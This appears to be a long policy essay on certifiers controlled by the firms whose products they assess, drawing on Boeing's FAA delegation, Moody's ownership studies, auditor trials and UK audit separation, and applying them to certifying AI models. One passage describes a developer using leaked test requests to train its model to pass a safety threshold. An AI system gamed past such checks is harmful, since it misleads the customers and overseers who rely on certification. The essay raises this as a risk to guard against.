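Congress changed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, part of *H. R. 133*. The FAA must now approve each new delegate that a company selects. Supervisors at makers of large aircraft can face civil penalties for interfering with delegates' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how people will react. Those assumptions were wrong for MCAS. A 2024 law added annual ethics training for delegates, according to CounselStack's *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447*.

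These reforms did not change who employs the delegates. The act also set up an expert panel to review the arrangement, and the panel's findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on over 250 interviews.

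The panel concluded that Boeing's restructured management of its delegates left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. Retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing uses to decide whom to furlough first, and the panel thought this affected how well delegates could do their work. Interviewees, including delegates, also doubted that Boeing's systems for reporting safety concerns would protect them.

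The panel found opportunities for retaliation, but its finding does not show how many cases occurred. The finding is still significant because those opportunities existed even after two Boeing crashes, a congressional investigation and a new law against interference.

The panel made 53 recommendations: 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

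### Delegation in 2026

The FAA has since given Boeing back some of the authority it had withdrawn. The agency took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). In September 2025 it let Boeing certify some of these aircraft again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 it extended Boeing's authority to all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026).

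The FAA justified this by comparing the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates with the weeks when the agency did. Over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in both, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). This is better evidence than a review of procedures, because both parties were checking aircraft from the same production lines. If Boeing's delegates had been much more lenient, they would probably have recorded fewer faults.

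The comparison is limited because the FAA's announcement gave no fault counts and Boeing knew that its future authority depended on the results. The trial also covered only the final check on finished aircraft, whereas MCAS was a design failure. An AI scheme could improve on the method by giving randomly chosen batches of tests to an outside evaluator without telling the developer which ones.

The FAA has been more cautious with designs. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other novel or safety-critical areas. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the agency cleared the larger MAX 10 in October after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. Current practice therefore resembles the EU's,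 with routine checks done inside the company and much of the difficult design review done outside it.

### The case for delegation

Expertise is a good argument for delegation. Aviation authorities around the world delegate because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. By the earlier calculation, if FAA engineers would find 60% of design faults and Boeing's delegates would find 90%, the delegates could suppress up to a third of the faults they found and still report as many as the FAA engineers would find. These figures are also invented, but the gap in knowledge may be at least as large for an AI model, because its developer has the training records and the engineers.

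Delegation also saves time. According to FAA data in the House committee's report, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. To take over that work, the FAA would have to hire many specialists, mostly from the manufacturers. The MAX-7 took almost a decade to approve, although its technical problems caused at least part of the delay.

US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, during about 90 million flights, and US regulators relied on delegates throughout. That record would be unlikely if delegates routinely approved dangerous designs. But the figure covers only US airlines, so it would exclude both MAX crashes even if it ran to 2019. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit.

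Finally, the FAA issues the type certificate itself, so delegates do not make the final decision on a design. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on the information the FAA has. The FAA approved the MAX without knowing about the ten-second test. In February 2017, a month before the approval, unions representing FAA engineers had warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features.

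### What a firewall needs

Assessors need protection in their careers as well as in their individual decisions. The FAA now approves new delegates, but Boeing still pays and ranks them, which the 2024 panel identified as the remaining weakness. Under a stronger firewall, an outside body would set or approve assessors' pay, promotion and dismissal. For an AI certifier, the firewall should also cover the director, because a director who depends on the operator can pass on its wishes without saying where they came from.

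Assessors also need a direct line to someone outside the company and a duty to report serious safety findings even if no rule has been broken. The CPSC's confidential channel addresses pressure on assessors, but the MAX shows that pressure is only part of the problem. In the running example, an assessor who found that a new trick worked on the developer's model would have to report it even if the official tests did not include it.

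The in-house body should have a narrow role, with outsiders setting the criteria and making the hardest judgments. It should also be barred from assessing competitors' products, as the EU requires. A frontier model is probably closer to a new aircraft design than to a toy, so outsiders would do much of its first assessment.

Someone outside must also repeat enough of the work to make a false certificate risky. In the illustrative model with P = 10, R = 20 and L = 50, the operator passes a bad product if the chance of exposure is below one in seven. A regulator could remove that incentive by retesting more than one in seven certified products at random, if its tests always revealed the fault. If the tests revealed the fault only half the time, the regulator would have to retest more than two in seven. Larger fines reduce the number of retests needed. With L = 200 and tests that always reveal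 the fault, retesting slightly more than one product in 22 would be enough.

The outside body must then be able to act on what it finds. The FAA took certification work back from Boeing and limited the company's monthly production of 737 MAX aircraft. Removing an individual delegate has been much slower, and in one case took more than three years after the FAA first had concerns. An AI developer could replace a model several times in that period, so an AI regulator would need the power to suspend an assessor or a certificate within days.

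An operator with no regulator above it can meet some of these conditions. It can separate the staff, keep the certifier away from rivals' models, publish the test results and pay an outside evaluator to repeat some of the tests. It cannot by itself provide an authority it has no power to overrule. It can withdraw a promise not to change the assessors' salaries, and a confidential report of pressure would go to someone it employs.

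The operator could try to bind itself, for example by giving an independent trust the permanent right to appoint the certifier's director and set its budget. A court might enforce such an arrangement, and it would be much better than an internal policy. But it would be stronger because the operator had given up much of its control, which partly separates the certifier from the operator. If the operator keeps full control, a firewall may well improve the developer's own testing, but customers should give the resulting certificate little more weight than the developer's own declaration.

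## Evidence from auditing and credit ratings

The Boeing record cannot show how much common control changes a certifier's judgments, because no independent certifier assessed the same aircraft. Credit ratings allow a better comparison, since competing agencies often rate the same bonds. Research on auditing mostly concerns who chooses and pays the auditor, a different conflict of interest with some of the same features.

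### Moody's and its two largest shareholders

Moody's rates the bonds that companies issue to borrow money. Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, owned Moody's from 1962 until October 2000, when Moody's became a separate listed company. Two investors held large stakes for the next ten years: Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, with 16.4% on average, and the asset manager Davis Selected Advisors, with 6.9%. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated companies in which these two had important investments more favourably than Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch did.

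*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015), an earlier version of the study, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of 9,550 new bonds that 972 companies issued between 2001 and 2010. A bond counted as related to Moody's if its issuer had made up at least 0.25% of either investor's portfolio in each of the previous four quarters, and 927 bonds met this test. After allowing for factors such as the issuer's size, debt, profits and industry, Moody's was 0.467 notches more generous than S&P on related bonds. A notch is one step on a scale of about 20 grades, so Moody's could have produced this average by raising slightly under half of the related bonds by one notch. S&P was no tougher on these bonds than on others, so the gap came from Moody's.

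Moody's was also slower to downgrade related companies. In 398 cases where both agencies made the same downgrade within a year of each other, Moody's lagged S&P by about 71 days more when the company was related. For an average bond, the better initial rating saved the issuer about $400,000 a year in interest. Investors did not seem to discount the rating to account for the shareholder tie.

The bias grew with the strength of the tie. It was 0.73 notches for the 10% of related companies in which the two investors held the largest stakes. It was also larger for Berkshire's companies (0.59 notches) than for Davis's (0.45). Companies tied to shareholders who held 5% of Moody's only briefly got no detectable benefit.

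If the estimates for Davis are right, a 10% ownership limit is too high to prevent this kind of bias. Davis never held more than 8.1% of Moody's in this period, so the EU's 10% threshold for a ban would not have applied unless Davis had significant influence over Moody's in some other way.

### Could something else explain the ratings?

Kedia and colleagues tested whether Moody's simply liked the same well-run companies as Berkshire and Davis. They looked at companies that the two investors had also held before Moody's was listed, and found no favourable treatment in that earlier period. This test is weaker than it looks, because Moody's became more lenient towards issuers in general after 2000. The main comparison avoids this problem because it sets related bonds against unrelated bonds from the same years.

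The study also found no sign that Moody's rated the related companies higher because it knew more about them. If it had known more, its higher ratings should have gone to companies with a lower estimated risk of default, and its rating changes should have moved the price of insurance against default more than usual. The study found neither. It could not test the ratings against actual defaults because no related bond defaulted within two years of issue.

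Moody's denies any bias. It told the Financial Times that share ownership has "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions" and that it keeps its analysts well apart from its commercial staff. A good counterexample is that it cut Berkshire's own top rating by two notches in April 2009, while Berkshire was its largest shareholder (McIntyre 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). But Berkshire was already on credit watch elsewhere, and sparing it would have been much more noticeable than rating hundreds of lesser bonds slightly too generously.

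Nobody has shown that either investor asked for anything. Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the researchers, told Emory Business that the study does not prove deliberate favouritism, "but there's a lot of statistical smoke". An instruction also seems unlikely because the sums were small. If Berkshire held 10% of a company that saved $400,000 a year, its share would be $40,000, which is little reason to risk the reputation of an agency it partly owned. Either something other than ownership explains part of the result, or people at Moody's favoured their owners' interests without being told to. If they did, firewalls that mainly block instructions may not prevent this kind of bias.

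Evidence from other owners is thinner. S&P belonged to the publisher McGraw-Hill, in which Goldman Sachs was a stable large shareholder for only three quarters. The 2015 version reports that S&P favoured Goldman's companies during that time, but the published version calls this evidence weak. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a later preprint, estimates how Moody's would have rated Berkshire's companies if Moody's had not gone public, and finds that it persistently inflated their ratings. The preprint uses a different method but studies the same agency and change of ownership, so it is more of a check on the first study than a second case.

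The Federal Reserve Board recognized the conflict of interest in a bank owning a rating agency long before anyone measured it. In 1984, Security Pacific Bank proposed to buy Duff and Phelps, then the fourth-largest rating agency. The Board ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings if the purchase went ahead, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

### Moody's before and after its listing

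An owner who wants more revenue can also weaken a certifier's standards, even without a stake in the products it certifies. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, tested an allegation from congressional hearings that this happened after Moody's went public. They found that Moody's ratings became more favourable to issuers than S&P's, especially for clients with whom Moody's had a stronger conflict of interest.

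According to a working version of the paper, Moody's was on average 0.302 notches tougher than S&P on 5,722 new bonds from 1995 to 1999, and 0.286 notches more generous than S&P on 2,783 new bonds from 2001 to 2005. That is a shift of 0.588 notches, and S&P's standards showed no change. The shift was larger for companies that issued many bonds and for large issuers of structured finance products. These products are securities built from pools of loans, and they were a lucrative business for Moody's.

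Moody's loosened its ratings even in the industries where competition from Fitch had changed least, so Fitch's expansion at the time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The change did not come from new leaders either, since the chief executive after the listing had been a senior manager at Moody's since 1996. The researchers suggest that executives' pay came to depend more directly on the rating business. Revenue is easy to measure and rewards come quickly, while a careless rating may take years to cause a loss.

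Former Moody's employees told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency rewarded compliant analysts with promotions, bonuses and stock options. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2008 that one managing director had quadrupled the agency's market share in mortgage securities after replacing nearly all the analysts in the group with people willing to use a new and possibly laxer method. These accounts come from a few people, some of whom had left the company, but an operator could influence a certifier through staffing in the same way.

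Before 2000, Dun & Bradstreet owned all of Moody's, and Moody's was slightly stricter than its main competitor. This is a reason not to blame ownership alone for lenient ratings. A parent company with little to gain from particular ratings may do no harm. The operator in the running example is in a different position because it sells one of the products that its certifier assesses.

### A randomised trial of who picks and pays the auditor

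The best-designed study in this field comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the auditing rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants kept the usual system, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor.

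The usual system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate that they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reports, and they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one would have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

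For the plants in the treatment group, the researchers changed four things:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund, whatever they reported.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
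- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but only 41% did in back-checks. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%.

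Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, in which plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, according to a survey about six months after the last audits. Capping the extreme readings from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group reduces this estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator usually threatened to close plants or cut off their power only when their pollution was many times the limit, so plants slightly above it had little reason to clean up. Honest certificates for AI models might have an equally limited effect if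 nobody acts when a model narrowly fails.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so its results do not show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year under either system, and even an honest certifier can similarly miss products whose makers do not seek certification.

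Studies of credit ratings also suggest that it matters who pays the agency. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team closer to the business did. This finding gives some support to separating teams inside a company, provided that the team better placed to judge makes the decision.

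Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to AI developers paying their auditors directly, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy. They do not recommend any yet, because evidence on how well these work "remains limited".

### Bias in assessors who try to be accurate

The Gujarat auditors probably knew that many of their readings were false. Laboratory experiments suggest that people can favour a client even when they are trying to be accurate. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 professional auditors judged five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

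The difference is modest, but a single sentence about who the client was produced it, with no real client present and no fee depending on the answer. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, on a second measure, the values they put on the disputed items, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

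Two further experiments used members of the public, mostly young adults. Participants advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, then privately estimated its true value. They earned $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' advisers still estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. When participants were asked how much their role had moved their estimates, their answers accounted for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

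Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between advisers on a fixed fee, who had nothing to gain from pleasing their side, and advisers whose pay depended on the sale price or on future business. In the last experiment, they varied how well the advisers knew their clients, and this made no significant difference either. But with only about nine advisers in each combination of role and condition, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect, so they do not show that pay is unimportant.

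This evidence casts doubt on a firewall that deals only with money. An assessor on a fixed salary who knows that the model belongs to a sister company may still interpret unclear results in its favor. The certifier could hide the developer's name from the people who grade the model's answers, although the model's style might reveal it. The evidence also fits the argument in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process the paper calls "moral seduction".

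### Enron and the research on consulting fees

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and overstated its profits before it went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff destroyed documents about Enron, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had stopped auditing.

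One case is not enough to show that the consulting fees caused Andersen's failure, though they became the best-known explanation for it. The audit alone was worth $25 million a year, already a strong reason to keep Enron happy. Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below the usual warning level of 10% or 15%. But a client that is minor for a firm can still be vital to the partners who serve it, so an AI certifier should probably check how much each of its teams depends on a single client.

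Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors of listed companies from selling those clients bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing, the design of financial information systems and several other services. Auditors could still sell a client tax advice if its audit committee, a group of independent directors, approved. The Act also moved the job of hiring the auditor from managers to this committee. But the client still pays the auditor, and Congress did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, although three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of such a rule.

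The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Such a body would give an operator's certifier an authority to answer to besides the operator, though it could not make the certifier independent.

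Research on whether consulting fees make audits worse is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services were more likely to narrowly meet analysts' profit forecasts and made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits. Both can be signs of manipulation. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) questioned this result because they found no systematic effect after adjusting for the companies' performance. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied a more direct measure of auditors' judgment, their warnings that a client may not survive, and found no link with consulting fees.

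The type of service an auditor sells to a company it audits may matter. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems, a service Congress had banned auditors from selling to audit clients. Corrections were less common among companies that bought tax services from their auditors and more common among those that bought other, unspecified services.

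None of these researchers could assign consulting contracts at random. A company in trouble may buy more advice and also have worse accounts, or an auditor may learn something from consulting that improves the audit. The research therefore gives only weak support for banning consulting. It is even less informative about common control, because a consulting client cannot appoint the audit firm's managers or take its profits.

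### How well the findings apply to common control

The study of Moody's shareholders deserves the most weight because it measures bias when a certifier's owners also invest in what it assesses. Common control would probably produce a larger bias, because the operator owns both companies outright and can choose the certifier's director, while Berkshire held only about a sixth of Moody's. S&P also published its own rating of each bond, so anyone could see where Moody's was more generous. An AI certifier might have no such competitor. Still, nobody can convert a half-notch difference in bond ratings into the chance that an unsafe model is certified, and nearly all the evidence comes from one agency in one decade.

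The study of Moody's listing is less directly relevant, since it concerns an owner's desire for revenue in general. It suggests that even a certifier with no sister company needs watching when its owners want rapid growth.

The Gujarat trial has the strongest design, but it applies only by analogy because the plants hired their auditors and did not own them. It is most useful as a guide to remedies. An AI authority could copy the back-checks and assign each model at random to a certifier with no tie to its developer. Central payment would be less effective for a certifier under common control, since the operator would still set the staff's salaries and could dismiss them. The experiments on judgment help explain why bias might persist without instructions or bonuses, but they asked strangers to value an invented company, which is a very different task from a month of safety testing.

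No study appears to have compared certifiers wholly owned by a product's maker with independent ones on the same products, using a reliable measure of which certifiers were right. The Moody's studies looked for leniency towards the owners' companies but not for harshness towards those companies' competitors, so only theory supports the concern that a certifier would treat its owner's rivals harshly. The studies also do not show whether a better firewall would have helped. Moody's says it had long kept its analysts separate, but in 2011 the SEC found that two of the larger rating agencies had no specific procedures for conflicts involving issuers that might be major shareholders.

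An AI scheme could start to answer some of these questions by combining the two best designs. An outside evaluator would repeat the certifier's tests on the sister company's model and on the rivals' models, then compare the gaps between its results and the certifier's. Suppose the certifier reports 16 usable answers in 20,000 attempts on each of three models. The outside evaluator, using the same number of attempts, finds 18 for each rival but 32 for the sister company's model. A difference in methods should affect all three models similarly, and chance would produce a gap as large as 16 against 32 only about 3% of the time. With 2,000 attempts on each model, the expected counts for the sister company's model would be roughly two and three, which are too small to distinguish bias from chance.

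## Phased separation and other interim safeguards

An operator that agrees to give up its certifier will usually still control it for months or years. During that time, outside retesting may need thousands of attempts to reveal bias. Phased separation is a plan to move the certifier out of the operator's control in steps, on set dates. How well it protects customers and rivals depends on the order of the steps and the safeguards that apply until the last one.

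### Degrees of separation

EU energy law has useful terms for these steps. A company that owns a power grid and also sells electricity has a reason to treat rival sellers badly, so the law requires it to separate the two businesses, a process called unbundling. Accounting unbundling requires separate accounts, functional unbundling separate management and decisions, legal unbundling a separate company, and ownership unbundling a separate owner. High-voltage grids generally need ownership unbundling or a close substitute, while larger local networks need only the other three.

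The table applies these terms to the five points of influence: criteria, tests, staffing and pay, the decision, and publication and withdrawal. It lists control of the board as an additional step because an operator can put its certifier into a separate company and still appoint every director.

| Degree | What the operator loses | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting: separate accounts | The ability to cut or subsidise the certifier's budget unnoticed | All five points of influence |
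| Functional: separate staff and decisions | Day-to-day influence over tests, decisions and publication | Criteria, the director's appointment, pay and budgets |
| Legal: a separate company | Very little, though the directors now owe duties to the certifier | The power to appoint and dismiss those directors |
| Board: a majority the operator cannot choose or remove | Criteria, staffing and pay, and the power to overrule decisions | Profits from the certifier and any funding it depends on |
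| Ownership: no shares or funding | The remaining profits and financial pressure | Contracts with the certifier and the effects of earlier choices |

The operator's earlier choices can affect certification long after they are made. If the operator had the certifier require the type of filter its own developer uses, that criterion would still put rivals at a disadvantage after the operator had sold its last share.

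The operator should give up control of the board before it sells its shares. As in the earlier example of the 8% stake, an operator that can still direct the certifier becomes more lenient as its share of the certifier's losses shrinks. If exposure would come only after the operator has sold all its shares, the buyer bears the certifier's entire loss, and the limit in the illustrative model with L = 50 rises from 14.3% to 10/50, or 20%. Selling the shares first could therefore make the certifier more lenient for a while, unless the new shareholders have enough power to resist the operator.

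### Safeguards during the transition

The most effective interim safeguard is probably to send the operator's own models to an outside certifier. This removes the operator's opportunity to favour its developer at all five points. Someone other than the operator should choose the outside certifier, preferably by lot, as in the Gujarat trial. Otherwise, two operators that each owned a certifier could agree to pass each other's models. Sending the operator's models elsewhere would not protect rivals, whose models and confidential files would still go to the operator's certifier.

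Recusal, or standing aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest, works for an assessor whose spouse owns shares in one developer, because a colleague can take over. It is less suitable for an operator that controls the certifier. The operator can leave the room while reviewers discuss its model, but the reviewers still know who appointed them. If everyone who answers to the operator stood aside, nobody at the certifier would be left to decide. Recusal is more useful for protecting rival developers. The operator and its developer's staff could agree never to see a rival's file or comment on the timing of a rival's assessment, and access logs would help show whether they had complied.

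Publishing the criteria lets rivals object to them before a test. The certifier should also publish the number of attempts and the rule for borderline results, but not the trick requests themselves, because developers could train their models to refuse those particular requests. A leak is a serious risk when the same operator controls the developer and the certifier. Suppose the developer's model gives 1.3 usable answers per thousand attempts, above the limit of one. If the developer obtains 30% of the requests and trains its model to refuse them all, the measured rate falls to about 0.9 and the model passes. An outside body could prevent this by keeping the requests and releasing them only when a test begins.

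In blind retesting, an outside evaluator repeats some assessments without knowing the certifier's results or, if possible, whose model it is testing. The certifier must not know beforehand which assessments the evaluator will repeat. If the operator's certifier still assesses its sister company's models, the evaluator should repeat more of those assessments as the sale approaches. The retest rate given earlier, slightly more than one product in seven, assumes that retests always reveal the fault, and it deters only an operator that expects to keep the certifier. If the results would come out only after the sale, the evaluator would have to retest more than one in five.

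An independent majority on the certifier's board can protect the director from the operator only if the majority can appoint the director and set the budget, and the operator cannot remove the board members. Protection for staff who report interference should continue after the sale, because the new owner may keep the managers they complained about.

### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard and the most common. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) observes that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure or consist entirely of it. In the running example, each certificate would state that the certifier's owner also owns an AI developer. In theory, customers could then give the certificate less weight, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can leave people worse off.

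Cain's doctoral dissertation describes the experiment in detail. The 147 student participants were either estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars, or advisers. Advisers could examine a jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and received one adviser's written suggestion. The researchers paid all estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for their estimator's accuracy and paid the others more if the estimator guessed high. Half of the estimators whose advisers benefited from high guesses read a prominent note disclosing this under the suggestion, and the rest were not told.

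The jars held $18.16 on average. The three groups of advisers gave these average suggestions:

| How the researchers paid advisers | Average suggestion | Excess over the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.48 | Less than $1 either way |
| For high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure therefore raised the average suggestion by $4. To be no worse off, estimators who knew about the conflict needed to discount the advice by at least $4 more than estimators who had not been warned, but they did not. They earned less than the unwarned estimators, and their advisers earned more.

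Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure both to offset the discount they expect and because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. According to a summary by Loewenstein and colleagues, many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they feared that obvious exaggeration would lose the estimator's trust. Participants also judged misleading advice to be less unethical if it followed a disclosure. In the main experiment, people estimating house prices in Pittsburgh again earned less when they knew about the adviser's conflict.

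People may also find it hard to discount a number they know is unreliable. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from somebody who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect on their answers.

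Disclosing a conflict of interest can increase the pressure to follow bad advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between two dice, one of which offered prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers earned a prize only if the other person chose the worse die. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people followed the advice without disclosure and 81% with it. People who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable rejecting it because that might look like an accusation. The effect was weaker if an outside source told them about the conflict privately, if they had time to think, or if they chose in private.

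These were small games among strangers, and the 2005 paper warned against generalising from them. "We do not believe that this is a general result", it said, as quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*. Loewenstein and colleagues cite other experiments in which disclosure worked better because people could punish biased advisers or learn from many rounds of feedback, but they doubt either is practical where bias is hard to identify. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments with results favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

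Some effects would probably be weaker for AI certificates. A company choosing a model from a list feels little social pressure to please the certifier, and a pass leaves less room for exaggeration than an estimate in dollars. But a reviewer who thinks customers have been warned may feel freer to pass a model with three usable answers in 2,000 attempts. A customer who has been warned also has no obvious way to discount a pass except to ignore it.

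Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also received unconflicted advice. This seemed to work only if both pieces of advice arrived at the same time, both were accurately labelled and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. An AI certification scheme could apply this by having an outside body publish the ownership tie between certifier and developer next to an independent evaluator's result for the same model. A vague notice that the certifier "may have relationships with developers" would be much less useful.

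### The separation of British audit practices

The largest recent example of phased separation comes from auditing in the United Kingdom. In 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, objected that firms whose main business was not auditing carried out so many audits. It worried that consulting, which brought in more money, would distract or influence auditors. It proposed that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, run their audit practices separately from their other work, without sharing profits between the two.

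The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, published principles for this "operational separation" on 6 July 2020. According to The Accountant (2020), it asked the four firms for plans by 23 October 2020 and for completion by 30 June 2024. The firms took part voluntarily. The current version of the principles, in the FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024), includes these requirements:

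- Independent non-executives chair the board that oversees the audit practice and hold a majority of its seats.
- A committee made up only of non-executives oversees audit partners' pay and promotion.
- The audit practice produces its own profit and loss account and earns at least 75% of its revenue from audit work.
- The audit practice pays a market price for help from specialists elsewhere in the firm.
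- Auditors earn nothing for sales they pass to the rest of the firm.
- A senior manager attests each year that the firm complies.

These rules amount to accounting unbundling and much of functional unbundling, but they give the audit board only limited power over who heads the audit practice. The firm's senior partner must consult the board about the head of audit, and the board may object to the appointment or seek the person's removal, but it does not have the final decision. The firms may still share profits between audit and the rest of the business, provided that audit partners' share is roughly in line with what the audit practice contributes, with no lasting subsidy in either direction. Audit and the rest of the firm also still have the same brand and owners.

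All four firms met the deadline (*Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation*, 2024). The FRC judged them "broadly compliant" for 2024 (*Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025*, 2025) and "materially compliant" for 2025 (*Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, 2026). By then it was trying out a system in which it fully reviewed two firms a year and the other two only attested that they still complied.

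Audits have improved since 2020, but separation may not be the reason. Among the audits the FRC inspected at the six largest firms, the share that needed no more than limited improvements was 70% in 2020/21, 74% in 2023/24 and 86% in 2024/25. It then fell to 83% in 2025/26, according to CPIA (2026), a British body that studies audit policy. Two of the six firms never had to separate. One of them, Forvis Mazars, rose from 44% to 90% in a single year, though the FRC inspected only ten of its audits in the second year. The same period also saw a new quality standard, closer supervision and heavy investment.

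Favourable accounts of separation come mostly from people with a stake in it. CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026) relies largely on feedback from the firms and their non-executives, who thought separation had improved the culture of audit practices. But some non-executives warned against overstating their influence, and CPIA concedes that the effect on quality is hard to isolate. International Tax Review's *Critics take apart UK plans to split Big Four audit practices* reports the objection that separation would leave "fundamental issues" untouched.

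The firms told CPIA that the hardest part of separation was deciding which tax and valuation specialists belonged inside the audit practice and what to charge for the rest. An AI certifier that borrows the developer's security engineers would face the same problem. The firms also found separation expensive and doubted that smaller firms could manage all of it. For a certifier with thirty employees, a sale might cost less than years of maintaining separate boards and accounts.

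The government had planned to back the arrangement with legislation, including a reserve power to make the firms split completely. It abandoned the bill in January 2026, after the firms had finished the transition. The FRC therefore lost the threat of stricter measures just as it began reviewing the firms less often. Other governments may still go further. *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'* (Jha, 2026) reported in July that Australia was considering breaking the firms up.

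### EY's abandoned split

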